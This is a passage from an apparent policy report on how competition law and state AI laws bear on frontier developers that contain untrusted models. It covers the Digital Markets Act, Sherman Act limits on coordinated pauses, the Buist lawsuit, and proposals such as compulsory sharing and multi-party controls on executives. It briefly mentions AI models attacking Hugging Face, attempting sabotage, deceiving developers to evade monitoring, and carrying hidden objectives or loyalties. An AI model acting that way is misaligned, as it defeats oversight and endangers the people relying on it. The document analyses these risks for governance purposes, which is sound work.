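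Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, explains when a dominant firm would break competition law by refusing competitors access to its AI model. Under the strict test from the *Magill*, *Bronner* and *IMS* cases, the refusal is unlawful only if the model is indispensable for competing, the refusal could eliminate competition, and the firm has no objective justification. If intellectual property protects the model, the refusal must also prevent the competitor from offering a new product. After a 2007 ruling against Microsoft, the Commission applied these conditions less strictly. Zapata Sevilla wants them applied strictly to AI models, arguing that easier access would reduce developers' incentive to improve the models.

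The Court of Justice has since relaxed the test for some platforms. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its system for cars, work with an app for finding and booking charging points. In February 2025 the Court ruled that access need not be indispensable if the dominant firm designed its platform for outside companies to use as well. Refusing access can then be an abuse, although a real threat to the platform's security can justify the refusal. The Court kept the strict test for assets that a firm has developed solely for its own business.

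A model trained only for a developer's own research would seem to fall under the strict test, though a rival might argue that frontier models are general-purpose and that the developer always meant to sell this one. If the developer gave access to a group of partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, excluded companies would have a stronger argument for the easier test. American law creates a similar risk, since the ruling in *Aspen Skiing* depended on the defendant ending a voluntary partnership. Both systems therefore give a cautious developer some reason never to start sharing, which would help it keep the gain from containment to itself.

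German competition law goes further than the EU treaty. Section 19a of the competition act lets the authorities impose duties on firms of "paramount significance" across markets without first proving dominance. But Zapata Sevilla notes that the section's fixed list of forbidden practices may not cover a refusal to provide an AI model.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU designed the Digital Markets Act to avoid slow disputes about dominance by imposing duties in advance on "gatekeepers", the companies whose large platforms connect businesses with consumers. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. The act covers 23 of the gatekeepers' services, such as Google Search and WhatsApp, none of which is an AI model.

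The EU's first review of the Digital Markets Act found no need to change the act but named AI and cloud computing as areas for special attention. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* explains that, for now, the Commission will not add generative AI to the kinds of service the act covers. Some generative AI services may not need to be added, because the act already covers virtual assistants. Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site, reports that the Commission plans to assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants.

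The July order against Google, issued under this act, requires the company to open Android and share search data with competitors, according to *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act* (Stan, 2026). The order could help a rival AI company reach customers and improve its products, but it does not require Google to share its Gemini models. A model that never leaves the company has no business users or consumers, so the act's duties would be hard to apply even if the Commission designated its developer a gatekeeper.

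The Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This is a different law, mainly about illegal content and risks to the public, and it gives competitors no right to use OpenAI's models.

### Current investigations and the speed of enforcement

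In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) reports that the main concern is harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC, adds that the FTC began work in the summer, may demand information from the companies and is considering allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. The investigation could uncover facts about internal models, but the companies could satisfy the FTC on all these points and still keep their leads.

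*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers have sued under competition law, but over an alleged agreement between developers to slow down. *The Bug* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Perkins Coie, finds that European authorities are moving beyond the supply of chips and data to study how companies distribute AI and build it into their products. The Android order fits this pattern and suggests that European officials are more likely to examine a developer's treatment of rival products than its private research.

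Even a strong case would take time.

| Proceeding | Stage reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| US government v. Apple, over smartphones | Court allowed the case to proceed | 15 months |
| *Trinko* | Supreme Court rejected the claim | More than 3½ years |
| Digital Markets Act investigations of Apple and Meta | Commission found breaches | 13 months |
| Digital Markets Act proceedings on Android and search data | Commission issued its order | Under 6 months |

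The dates in the Apple case come from *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, an article by the economic consultancy Fideres. The Commission was quicker with Google, but Google still has until January 2027 to share the search data and until July 2027 to open Android, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*.

If scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at the recent rate of 29 points a year, they would rise by about 36 points in 15 months, more than the 27 points separating OpenAI's o3 from GPT-6.2 Astra. By the time a judge examined the market, it might have little in common with the one described in the original complaint.

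Fast progress can also make a lawsuit unnecessary. A monopoly case filed against Google at the height of its lead in late 2025 would probably still have been in its early stages when that lead disappeared. Slow litigation matters most if a research feedback loop makes the leader impossible to catch. A court could order a developer to change its conduct while the case continued, but the plaintiff would first have to show that it was likely to win, which *Trinko* makes difficult. Damages, which American courts can triple, would compensate a rival but would not restore its lost research time.

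### The harms that competition law counts

Since the 1970s, American courts have mostly judged a firm's conduct by how it affects consumers, especially through prices, output and quality. Zapata Sevilla traces this approach to Robert Bork's book *The Antitrust Paradox* and contrasts it with Lina Khan's argument that the law should protect competitive markets themselves. European authorities never fully adopted Bork's approach and now pay more attention to market structure. Neither approach requires a court to ask whether a company has become too powerful for a government to control.

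Competition law leaves out much of the harm described in the scenarios about political power. Suppose a developer used a contained model to produce excellent intelligence analysis and sold it to a government at half the usual price. The government would be a satisfied customer. If the analysis helped the president spy on opponents, that would be a matter for constitutional, criminal or surveillance law. A competition authority might object if the developer had excluded other suppliers, but its complaint would be about the harm to those suppliers, not to the president's opponents.

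Colville argues that control of AI assistants would give companies political power, because people increasingly rely on these assistants for news and decisions. A company could also threaten to withdraw services that people or governments depend on. In a competitive market, users could switch assistants if they distrusted the one they had. Competition law may therefore limit political power indirectly by keeping several suppliers in business, even though judges do not measure that power.

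This protection works only if officials enforce the law. The president in the Apex AI scenario failed to block a merger because he relied on biased advice.

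## Antitrust limits on sharing safety methods and slowing down together

American antitrust law mostly leaves a developer alone if it gains its lead by containing a model well, but it is much stricter with rivals that cooperate. This complicates efforts to prevent a lasting lead, because the two most obvious remedies require cooperation. The leader could share its containment methods so that rivals could safely use their own untrusted models, or all the developers could agree to slow down. Both remedies carry some legal risk. The law has good reason to be strict, since companies that meet to discuss safety could also form a cartel by agreeing on ways to keep newcomers out.

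Sharing safety methods helps rivals catch up with the leading developer, but slowing everyone down may preserve its lead.

### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal for companies to join together to restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a violation requires an agreement. A company that decides by itself to delay a model does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.

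Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are automatically ("per se") illegal, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts don't consider the reasons for these agreements.

Suppose the owner of the jewellery workshop taught a competitor how she weighs gold and inspects rings. A court would apply the rule of reason and would probably approve, because customers could then choose between two workshops that sell carefully weighed and inspected rings. If the two owners instead agreed to make only 50 rings a month each, the agreement would be illegal even if they believed it would prevent accidents caused by tiredness.

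The leading case on output limits is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had restricted how many football games its members could televise. The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits automatically "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". It made an exception for the NCAA because sports teams have to agree on some rules to have any games to sell. But it still struck down the television limits after weighing them under the rule of reason.

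Felstead points out that courts may also decline to condemn an arrangement automatically if they have little experience with it. AI developers could try this argument, since a pause triggered by a dangerous test result is unlike an ordinary cartel. The sports argument would be harder to make, because developers can produce AI models without agreeing on how fast to improve them.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count in the developers' favour. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and a court could not decide otherwise for one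 profession.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different. A court might be more sympathetic to a pause because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of testing that argument in court. A lawsuit could last for years and end in triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials approved of the pause.

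The engineers' case is a much bigger problem for slowing down than for sharing methods. Developers who agree to slow down have to argue, much as the engineers did, that less competition is safer. Those who share containment methods can instead argue that customers will get better products from more companies, a benefit courts readily accept.

### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

Joint testing is among the legally safest kinds of cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. If so, antitrust worries kept them from testing the models that matter most for containment.

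Exchanging safety methods and incident reports is also unlikely to cause serious antitrust trouble. The danger comes from exchanging commercially sensitive information such as prices, customer data and release dates, which can help rivals collude even without an explicit agreement. Containment makes it harder to separate such information from the safety lessons, because a developer cannot easily describe an unreleased model's sabotage attempt without revealing something about what the model can do.

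A developer could avoid most of these problems by publishing its methods, because publishing requires no agreement with anyone. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for keeping the general principles of containment secret, though it is a better one for withholding details that would help attackers, because a developer might reasonably share those only with rivals it trusted.

The law already gives joint research some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason, and lets companies that notify the government avoid triple damages. But the protection covers only work under a contract. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by lawyers, argues that safety research often moves too fast for formal contracts.

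Companies also had official guidelines from 2000 until December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew them. The agencies have since asked for comments on a replacement. Under the guidelines, they generally presumed that a collaboration was lawful if the partners together had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three other independent research efforts could take the place of theirs. The 20% limit would not have helped the leading developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI together had 86% of business spending on model APIs in September 2026.

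A joint pause carries much more antitrust risk than sharing safety methods. The most detailed plan for one, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Work resumes only after somebody has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

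Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing, and Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to it. The risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. A contract between developers to pause could be automatically illegal as a limit on output.

In an intermediate version, each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause if any developer's model fails a test. This is easier to defend because the tests would be objective, but one company's failure would still stop another company's work. If a law required the pause, there would be no antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

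| Arrangement | Legal risk | Likely effect on a lead gained through containment |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes its methods | Very low | Shrinks it |
| Rivals test each other's models | Low | Shrinks it slightly |
| Rivals exchange methods and incident reports | Low, unless they also exchange commercial plans | Shrinks it |
| A developer pauses by its own choice | Low | Shrinks it if the leader pauses |
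| Developers make separate contracts with one auditor | Substantial | Mostly preserves it |
| Developers agree with each other to pause | High | Mostly preserves it |
| A law requires everyone to pause | None under antitrust law | Depends on the law |

The legal ranking is Felstead's, except for publication, which is low-risk because it involves no agreement. The effects on a developer's lead are inferences from how each arrangement works. On the whole, the arrangements that would help rivals most are also the safest legally.

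### Why an effective pause looks like a cartel

Developers want binding commitments because slowing down alone could put them at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat.

Suppose two developers each value a careful joint pace at 6 and an all-out race at 3. If one races while the other is careful, the racer gets 8 and the careful one gets 1. Racing is better for each developer whatever the other does, since 8 is more than 6 and 3 is more than 1. Both therefore race and get 3 each, although each could have had 6.

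A penalty can solve this. Racing gives each developer an advantage of 2 over being careful, so if q is the chance of catching a developer that races and p is the penalty, both will keep to the careful pace when

q × p > 2

A penalty slightly above 2 is enough if inspectors catch every violation, but it must be above 4 if they catch only half. A weak penalty therefore works only with good inspection, and promises with no penalty have no effect.

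A pause needs firm commitments, a duty to notify other developers, inspection and some consequence for cheating, but a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that rivals had agreed to limit output. Felstead considers this the hardest difficulty. Developers can make the agreement vaguer to reduce the legal risk, but then it is less likely to work.

OpenAI's charter contains an early example, a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead thinks a promise only to stop competing could count as a decision by OpenAI alone. Assisting a rival would presumably require the rival's consent, which might make the arrangement an illegal agreement. It would also give the leading project the help of one of its strongest competitors. That could concentrate power more than the race would, even though OpenAI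 made the promise for safety reasons.

### The bill and the July statement

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) and Representatives Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would create a narrow antitrust exemption.

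The bill is modeled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. According to Just Security, it would let AI developers share information, help each other and coordinate delays in developing or releasing models, but only to deal with six kinds of risk. These include a substantial reduction in people's ability to oversee or disable AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other listed risks. Containment exists to preserve people's ability to oversee and disable AI, so the bill would probably protect developers who shared containment methods.

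A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address one of these risks. It would need internal controls on how it used what it learned from rivals, and would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law. A court could also stop well-intentioned conduct likely to increase the risk. The lawyers who wrote the Just Security article think these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but they support the bill and advised its sponsors on it.

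The "exclusively" condition is hard to meet because executives usually have several reasons for a decision. A plaintiff would look for evidence that one of them was to protect the company's lead.

The bill would also protect some cooperation that helps the leading developers stay ahead. Its list of risks includes distillation by China and three other countries, in which developers there train models on the outputs of American ones. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut this lead to 4 to 6 months. He said antitrust concerns had kept the forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

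A Chinese developer needs access to only one of several similar American models to distill it, so American developers could counter distillation by jointly restricting early access to their best models. There may be good security reasons for this, but cheap Chinese models also give customers an alternative to the American leaders. The antitrust exemption could therefore protect those leaders from competition while making them share more with each other.

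Smaller companies could use the exemption too, which would be an improvement on the Frontier Model Forum. The forum includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not startups or Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. If only the members exchanged containment methods, they would become more equal to each other but move further ahead of everyone else. Any company that joined later would still have to pay the fixed costs of containment.

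Five days after the sponsors introduced the bill, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately.

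OpenAI's models had recently attacked Hugging Face, which alarmed many people in the industry. Experts told Nolan that developers wanted a neutral body to verify any slowdown because a company that slowed down alone might lose ground to less cautious rivals. On 4 August, the office of Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026) announced that he supported the statement and was calling for clear, mandatory rules.

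### Amodei's proposal and the lawsuit

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the July statement, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a more capable group of agents behaving as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack could cause catastrophic damage. He expects developers to go on training models, but wants them to take enough time to make each one safe. He argues that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

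His plan has three parts. Each developer would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whatever others did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei recognised that the second part could violate antitrust law. He wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company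 had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Politicians were less enthusiastic. Huamani reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition.

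On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other subscribers across the country. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* accuse the companies of violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable, and they seek triple damages and an order to stop.

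The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They say Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. They treat his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They don't claim that the companies made up their safety concerns, and they don't object to the companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety.

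The main weakness of the case is the alleged agreement. Executives who say in public that the industry should slow down have not necessarily promised each other to do so. The replies set no pace, dates or penalty for going faster, so by the standard of the earlier example, nothing stopped anyone from cheating. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it describes rivals actually working together. But the companies may have spent those weeks comparing safety tests, which would carry fairly little legal risk.

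Harm to subscribers may also be hard to prove. Anthropic and OpenAI both released better models in November, and progress at both companies had sped up during the year. The plaintiffs could argue that their subscriptions would have improved faster without an agreement, but they would have to show by how much.

No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because it shows how quickly a public discussion about safety can lead to a claim for triple damages. Company lawyers may advise executives to avoid public proposals of this kind. If the companies talked in private instead, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether they were discussing safety or protecting their position.

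*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes a law with five elements, including embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. Compulsory rules would avoid the problem in *Buist* because developers would slow down to comply with the law. Anthropic has also begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. Delaying its own training, as it said in November it would, is fairly safe legally, though the plaintiffs could try to present the delay as Anthropic fulfilling its part of an agreement.

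### Whether a slowdown would protect today's leaders

The strongest political objection to a joint slowdown is that the companies proposing it are already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was worried enough to propose a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

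Karpf also criticises the comparison between embedded evaluators and supervisors inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator the company has invited in can report a problem but doesn't have the threat of such penalties behind it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They still want better-structured safety talks until the government provides leadership.

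Amodei's reasoning gives critics some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably means that no careful company should lose out to a reckless one. But if no developer loses its advantage, the leader stays ahead, and a plaintiff could quote the same words to dispute that safety was the exclusive purpose.

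How much a slowdown would protect the leader depends on what it limits. On Anthropic's capability index, its best released model was 3 points ahead of OpenAI's, worth about five weeks at the recent rate of 29 points a year. If both companies worked at half speed, the gap would still be 3 points, but OpenAI would need

3 / 14.5 × 52 ≈ 11 weeks

to reach Anthropic's current level. The lead would be the same in performance and twice as long in time. If both stopped completely for six months and then resumed at the old speed, OpenAI would be five weeks of work behind, as before. A ceiling on capability would have the opposite effect, because Anthropic would have to stop at the ceiling and OpenAI would reach it five weeks later.

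Pausing only the model that failed a test would help rivals catch up, since the leading developer would usually reach dangerous capabilities first. The plan by Alaga and Schuett removes most of this effect by making developers of similar models pause too. The leader can then accept the plan more easily, but is also more likely to stay ahead.

Amodei replies to such criticism that a leader can raise standards across the industry. He argues that when a responsible practice helps Anthropic attract recruits, other companies copy it, and that this works better if Anthropic is ahead. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for safety. The training delay it announced in November is some evidence for this, since the delay is longer than its measured lead.

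Anthropic argued in June that a slowdown is dangerous if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. That is a serious concern if the developers behind the leader are reckless. But every leader has an interest in believing its rivals are reckless, and Felstead notes that each developer may think itself more careful than the others.

Supporters of a slowdown have a better reply if AI research speeds itself up. If that feedback loop is strong, a five-week lead could leave the leader's software about eight times as efficient as its rival's, as in the earlier calculation. Slowing down before then would keep the gap small and give rivals and governments more time to respond, so the race would entrench the leader more than the slowdown would. If the loop is weak, rivals would probably have kept catching up without a slowdown, and the critics' objection is stronger.

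Any slowdown would also have to cover internal research, since developers that agreed only to delay releases could keep using their contained models privately. The July bill would allow companies to coordinate delays in both development and release, but would let them choose which to delay.

A pause could also widen the lead of a developer with good containment if developers may resume work once they meet a safety threshold, because that developer might meet it first. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that a contained model lets Firm A work at 3.4 times the ordinary pace and that A may resume three months before Firm B. If B has to stop all its research during those months, A gains 3 × 3.4 = 10.2 months of ordinary research on B. Without the pause, B could have kept working at the ordinary pace with its older models, and A would have gained only 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 months.

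The pause would therefore have made A's private containment method more valuable. Developers could avoid this by sharing their containment methods before the pause, so that A and B could meet the threshold at about the same time. Sharing the methods is much easier to defend under antitrust law than the pause itself.

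## Governance proposals tested against the argument

A ban on using untrusted models would block step 1 of the argument, since developers would have to shelve them. But it would also prevent any safety research those models could do, and it would give developers a reason to declare their models trustworthy on weak evidence. Most proposals therefore allow containment and target a later step. They are meant to stop the developer from keeping the gain to itself, turning it into power, or hiding it from outsiders.

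### Sharing a model that the developer uses internally

Ajeya Cotra's proposal addresses step 2 most directly. In her Planned Obsolescence essay, she suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. A developer then couldn't do its research with a model that nobody else could buy. She also considered keeping several companies at the same level instead, but thinks this would be hard to engineer and that a tighter race would leave less time for alignment and control.

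A duty to sell would also help with step 5, because customers would quickly find out what the model could do. Cotra notes that a third party would have to verify compliance. That would be difficult, since a developer has many experimental versions of a model at any time and could call its best one unfinished. A regulator would also have to control the price, or the developer could comply by offering the model at a price no one would pay.

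For an untrusted model, the duty conflicts with safety. Suppose the developer's own containment has a 1% chance of failing badly in a year, and ten customers run the model under weaker containment, each with a 3% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99 × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 27%

The developer could reduce this risk by selling access only through its own computers, with its own limits in place. Or it could stop using the model, in which case the duty would work much like a ban.

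Supervised sharing, which Forethought's coup report recommends, is safer. Trusted outsiders, such as auditors, government safety institutes and both branches of government, would get access to capabilities too dangerous for the public, while several parties monitor how they use them. Who should get access depends on the capability. Hacking tools should go first to people who defend critical systems. Where full publication would be harmful, strategic advice should still go to almost everyone, including opposition parties and foreign governments. According to the report, the main arrangement to avoid is one in which only a single person or group has access.

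For AI research, however, the report lists only employees and auditors as users. They could look for hidden loyalties in new models, but they wouldn't use the model to compete with the developer. Supervised sharing would therefore do more to limit secrecy and political misuse than to keep the developer's capability lead from growing. Shrinking the lead would require giving rivals access, and a neutral operator might have to run the model so that the developer couldn't see the rivals' research. That operator would need containment as good as the developer's.

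No American law requires either kind of sharing. Project Glasswing came fairly close to supervised access, but Anthropic chose the partners. Under a legal duty to share, someone other than the developer could choose them.

### Limits on executives

Cotra also proposes making companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train them differently. This proposal targets step 4. Forethought would write similar rules into government contracts and model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave, but admits that the rules are hard to draft. A model may have to interpret an ambiguous law while two officials give it contradictory orders, and some steps towards a coup, such as building in a hidden loyalty, may not be illegal at all. Rules that are too cautious would also reduce productivity,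 which gives an ambitious leader an excuse to remove them.

Training an untrusted model to obey the law doesn't solve the problem, because the developer can't tell whether the training worked. The controls on executives are much more useful. A contained model already works under permissions, logs and human approvals, so the important question is who can change them. In the jewellery workshop, the owner would be unable to open the safe without a second key held by somebody she couldn't dismiss.

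Forethought wants security that holds even against a company's most senior people. Different teams would control different stages of development, several people would review the code, and access to an unrestricted model would need more than one approval. Staff would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so they could later check whether anyone had altered it. These measures slow research. Detailed logs also carry a legal risk, because a court can demand them as evidence.

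Outsiders would have to check that the controls were real, and shallow access probably wouldn't be enough. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Every team that could see the model's training data found the objective, but the team that could only query the model did not.

Independent boards are another check on executives. Amodei argues that AI companies need more separation of power than ordinary firms, citing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He thinks the industry should go further. A board may be able to dismiss the chief executive, which auditors cannot do, but it learns about the company mostly from the executives it supervises. It may also approve of the company's growing lead, since a company that believes in its mission will usually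 think staying ahead serves that mission. Boards therefore protect better against one person seizing control of the company than against the company becoming too powerful.

Companies can adopt such structures without waiting for a legislature, but they can also abandon them more easily than they could escape a law.

### Several suppliers or one public project

A government can reduce its dependence on one developer by buying critical systems from several. Forethought recommends this especially for military AI. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of secretly serving somebody else, and a plot succeeds only if both do. If the suppliers are independent, the plot has a 1% chance of success. If both build on the same developer's model, the chance is 10% again, and Forethought warns about this kind of shared dependence. Two suppliers that bought the same containment software would also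 share its faults.

The main drawback is that some of the government's systems would run on the second-best model. This hardly matters when the gap between models is a few weeks. But if one developer is far ahead, the second supplier may be unable to detect faults in the leader's systems or defend against them, so the protection is weakest when the government most needs it.

Merging the developers into one public project would end the domestic race, and the former rivals would all share their containment methods. In the simple race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability have a 50% chance of disaster at maximum enmity, while a lone team takes every precaution because it has nothing to gain by cutting safety. But if a hostile country ran its own project, there would again be two teams and a 50% chance of disaster.

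A centralised project would have all the gain from containment, and companies would keep none of it. Forethought gives several reasons to expect centralisation to raise the risk of a coup. Nobody outside the project would understand its models well enough to check them for hidden loyalties, and the project's own checks might rely on AI that was itself disloyal. Because the project would not have to compete for customers, it would have little reason to share its best models, and the government and army would depend on a single supplier. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks.

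Several governments could run such a project together. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement, under which the United States, Britain and Canada set up a joint committee to manage the development of nuclear weapons. A president who wanted to misuse a joint AI project would need foreign partners to cooperate or ignore the misuse, although the computers would still be on territory that some government controls.

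### What three states already require

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. These laws mostly address step 5, by giving officials more information about what developers are doing.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. But large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. They must report any critical safety incident within 15 days, whether or not it involved internal use.

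The summaries are confidential. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed internal models from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals what it spends on them in about 13 minutes. A developer that cared mainly about money could easily ignore the fine, though a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general would also hurt its reputation.

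The definition of catastrophic risk matters more than the size of the penalty. It covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps create certain weapons, commits serious crimes without human supervision or escapes control. It does not cover a developer's lead in capability. The better a developer contained its model, the less risk it would have to report, so a developer with perfect containment could truthfully report a low risk while its lead grew.

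The law treats attempted sabotage in a similar way. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, the episode counts as a critical incident only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If containment stopped the attempt, the developer can argue that the risk didn't rise. Under the law, companies could therefore still keep contained incidents quiet, as Kulveit fears, although a cautious developer might report them anyway.

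The law has two other gaps. First, it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer, though some may qualify because the count includes later stages of training. The state must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. Second, the law protects employees who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so the law wouldn't clearly protect a researcher who reported a concern to one.

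*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, argues that how California applies its law has consequences well beyond the state. Much of the California law's text reappears in New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote through the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the amendments in March, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

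From then on, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This includes models used only internally. The statement lists little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement creates a register, not a licence. But the regulator, the Department of Financial Services, can require additional reporting by regulation. It could probably ask developers how capable their internal models are without a new law, if it concluded that this would help safety and transparency.

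New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $3 million for a repeat violation. But the legislature removed outside audits and whistleblower protections from the bill before it became law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois kept both. It is the only one of the three states to require yearly audits, which start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published framework, and examines its internal controls. The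 audit also covers internal use, because the framework has to cover it.

However, the developer writes the framework it is audited against, and a vague framework is easier to pass. The developer may also remove trade secrets from the copy of the audit report it gives state officials. A capability lead is probably one of its most valuable trade secrets, so officials might receive a favourable report that omits the lead.

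### Federal commitments and bills

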